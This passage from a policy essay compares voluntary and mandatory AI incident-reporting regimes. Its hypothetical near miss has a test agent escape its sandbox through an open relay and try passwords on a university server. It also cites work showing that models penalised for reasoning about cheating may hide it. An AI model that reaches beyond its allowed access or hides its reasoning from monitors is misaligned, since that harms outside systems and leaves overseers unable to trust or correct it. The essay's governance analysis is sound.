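These are experts' recommendations and nobody has tested them as a set, but most match the experience of other sectors. For example, AIS offered legal protection and free access but still lost participants. The Frontier Model Forum's most visible progress has been on scope. Its agreement limits both what members share and how they use it, with nine permitted purposes, all related to safety or security.

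The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together in an industry with so few developers. An analyst who takes a month to disguise a report may protect its source but leave the other companies exposed. One solution is to send the defensive step before the full report. An alert such as "Check whether your test environment can reach the internet through its software downloads" lets competitors act immediately and reveals little about who had the problem.

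### One near miss under two regimes

Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent repairs software. The agent can download approved software through a relay server but is supposed to have no other internet access. It discovers that the relay forwards other requests too, and tries three passwords on a university's server. All three fail, and it returns to its task. An engineer notices the requests in the logs nine days later. A colleague had pointed out the relay's weakness two months before, but nobody had fixed it.

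Nobody is harmed, so this is a near miss in the usual sense, although it would probably count as a control incident under the federal guidance. California and the EU would probably not require a report. The table compares an exchange like SAFE with a mandatory regime that has adopted GovAI's recommendations.

| | Voluntary exchange | Mandatory regime |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hear about the escape? | Only if the developer is a member and follows its rules | Yes, if the developer obeys the law or an audit finds the escape |
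| Does it learn how the agent got out? | Yes, from the engineers | Yes, from the report or the preserved records |
| Does it learn about the nine days and the earlier warning? | Only if the developer mentions them | Probably, if there is an investigation |
| When do other developers hear? | Possibly within days | Possibly months later, unless the authority sends an early warning |
| Does anybody check the repair? | Not necessarily | Yes |
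| Does it hear about odd behaviour that fits no definition? | Possibly, in conversation | Probably not |

In the exchange, an analyst might match the report with one from a second member and warn all members to check their relays. The developer's lawyers would probably remove the colleague's warning from the account, because it could make the developer look negligent. A third developer outside the exchange might never hear about the problem.

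Under the mandatory regime, investigators could look for causes that the engineers had missed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of such incidents into three groups and identify the records needed to investigate them. Applied to this case, the causes might include:

- **System factors**, such as training that rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any available means. Investigators would need documentation of the training.
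- **Contextual factors**, such as the open relay. They would need information about the agent's tools and permissions.
- **Cognitive errors**, such as treating the university's server as part of the test. They would need a log of the agent's actions and its written reasoning.

An agent's written reasoning may be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. Developers who trained agents to write reasoning that looked harmless to investigators could destroy the evidence that the rule was meant to preserve.

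The investigation might also never happen. GovAI recommends investigating only sufficiently serious near misses, and an official could reasonably decide that three failed passwords don't qualify. The authority would still have the developer's report and its plan to repair the relay, but perhaps nobody outside the company would ask why it had ignored the first warning.
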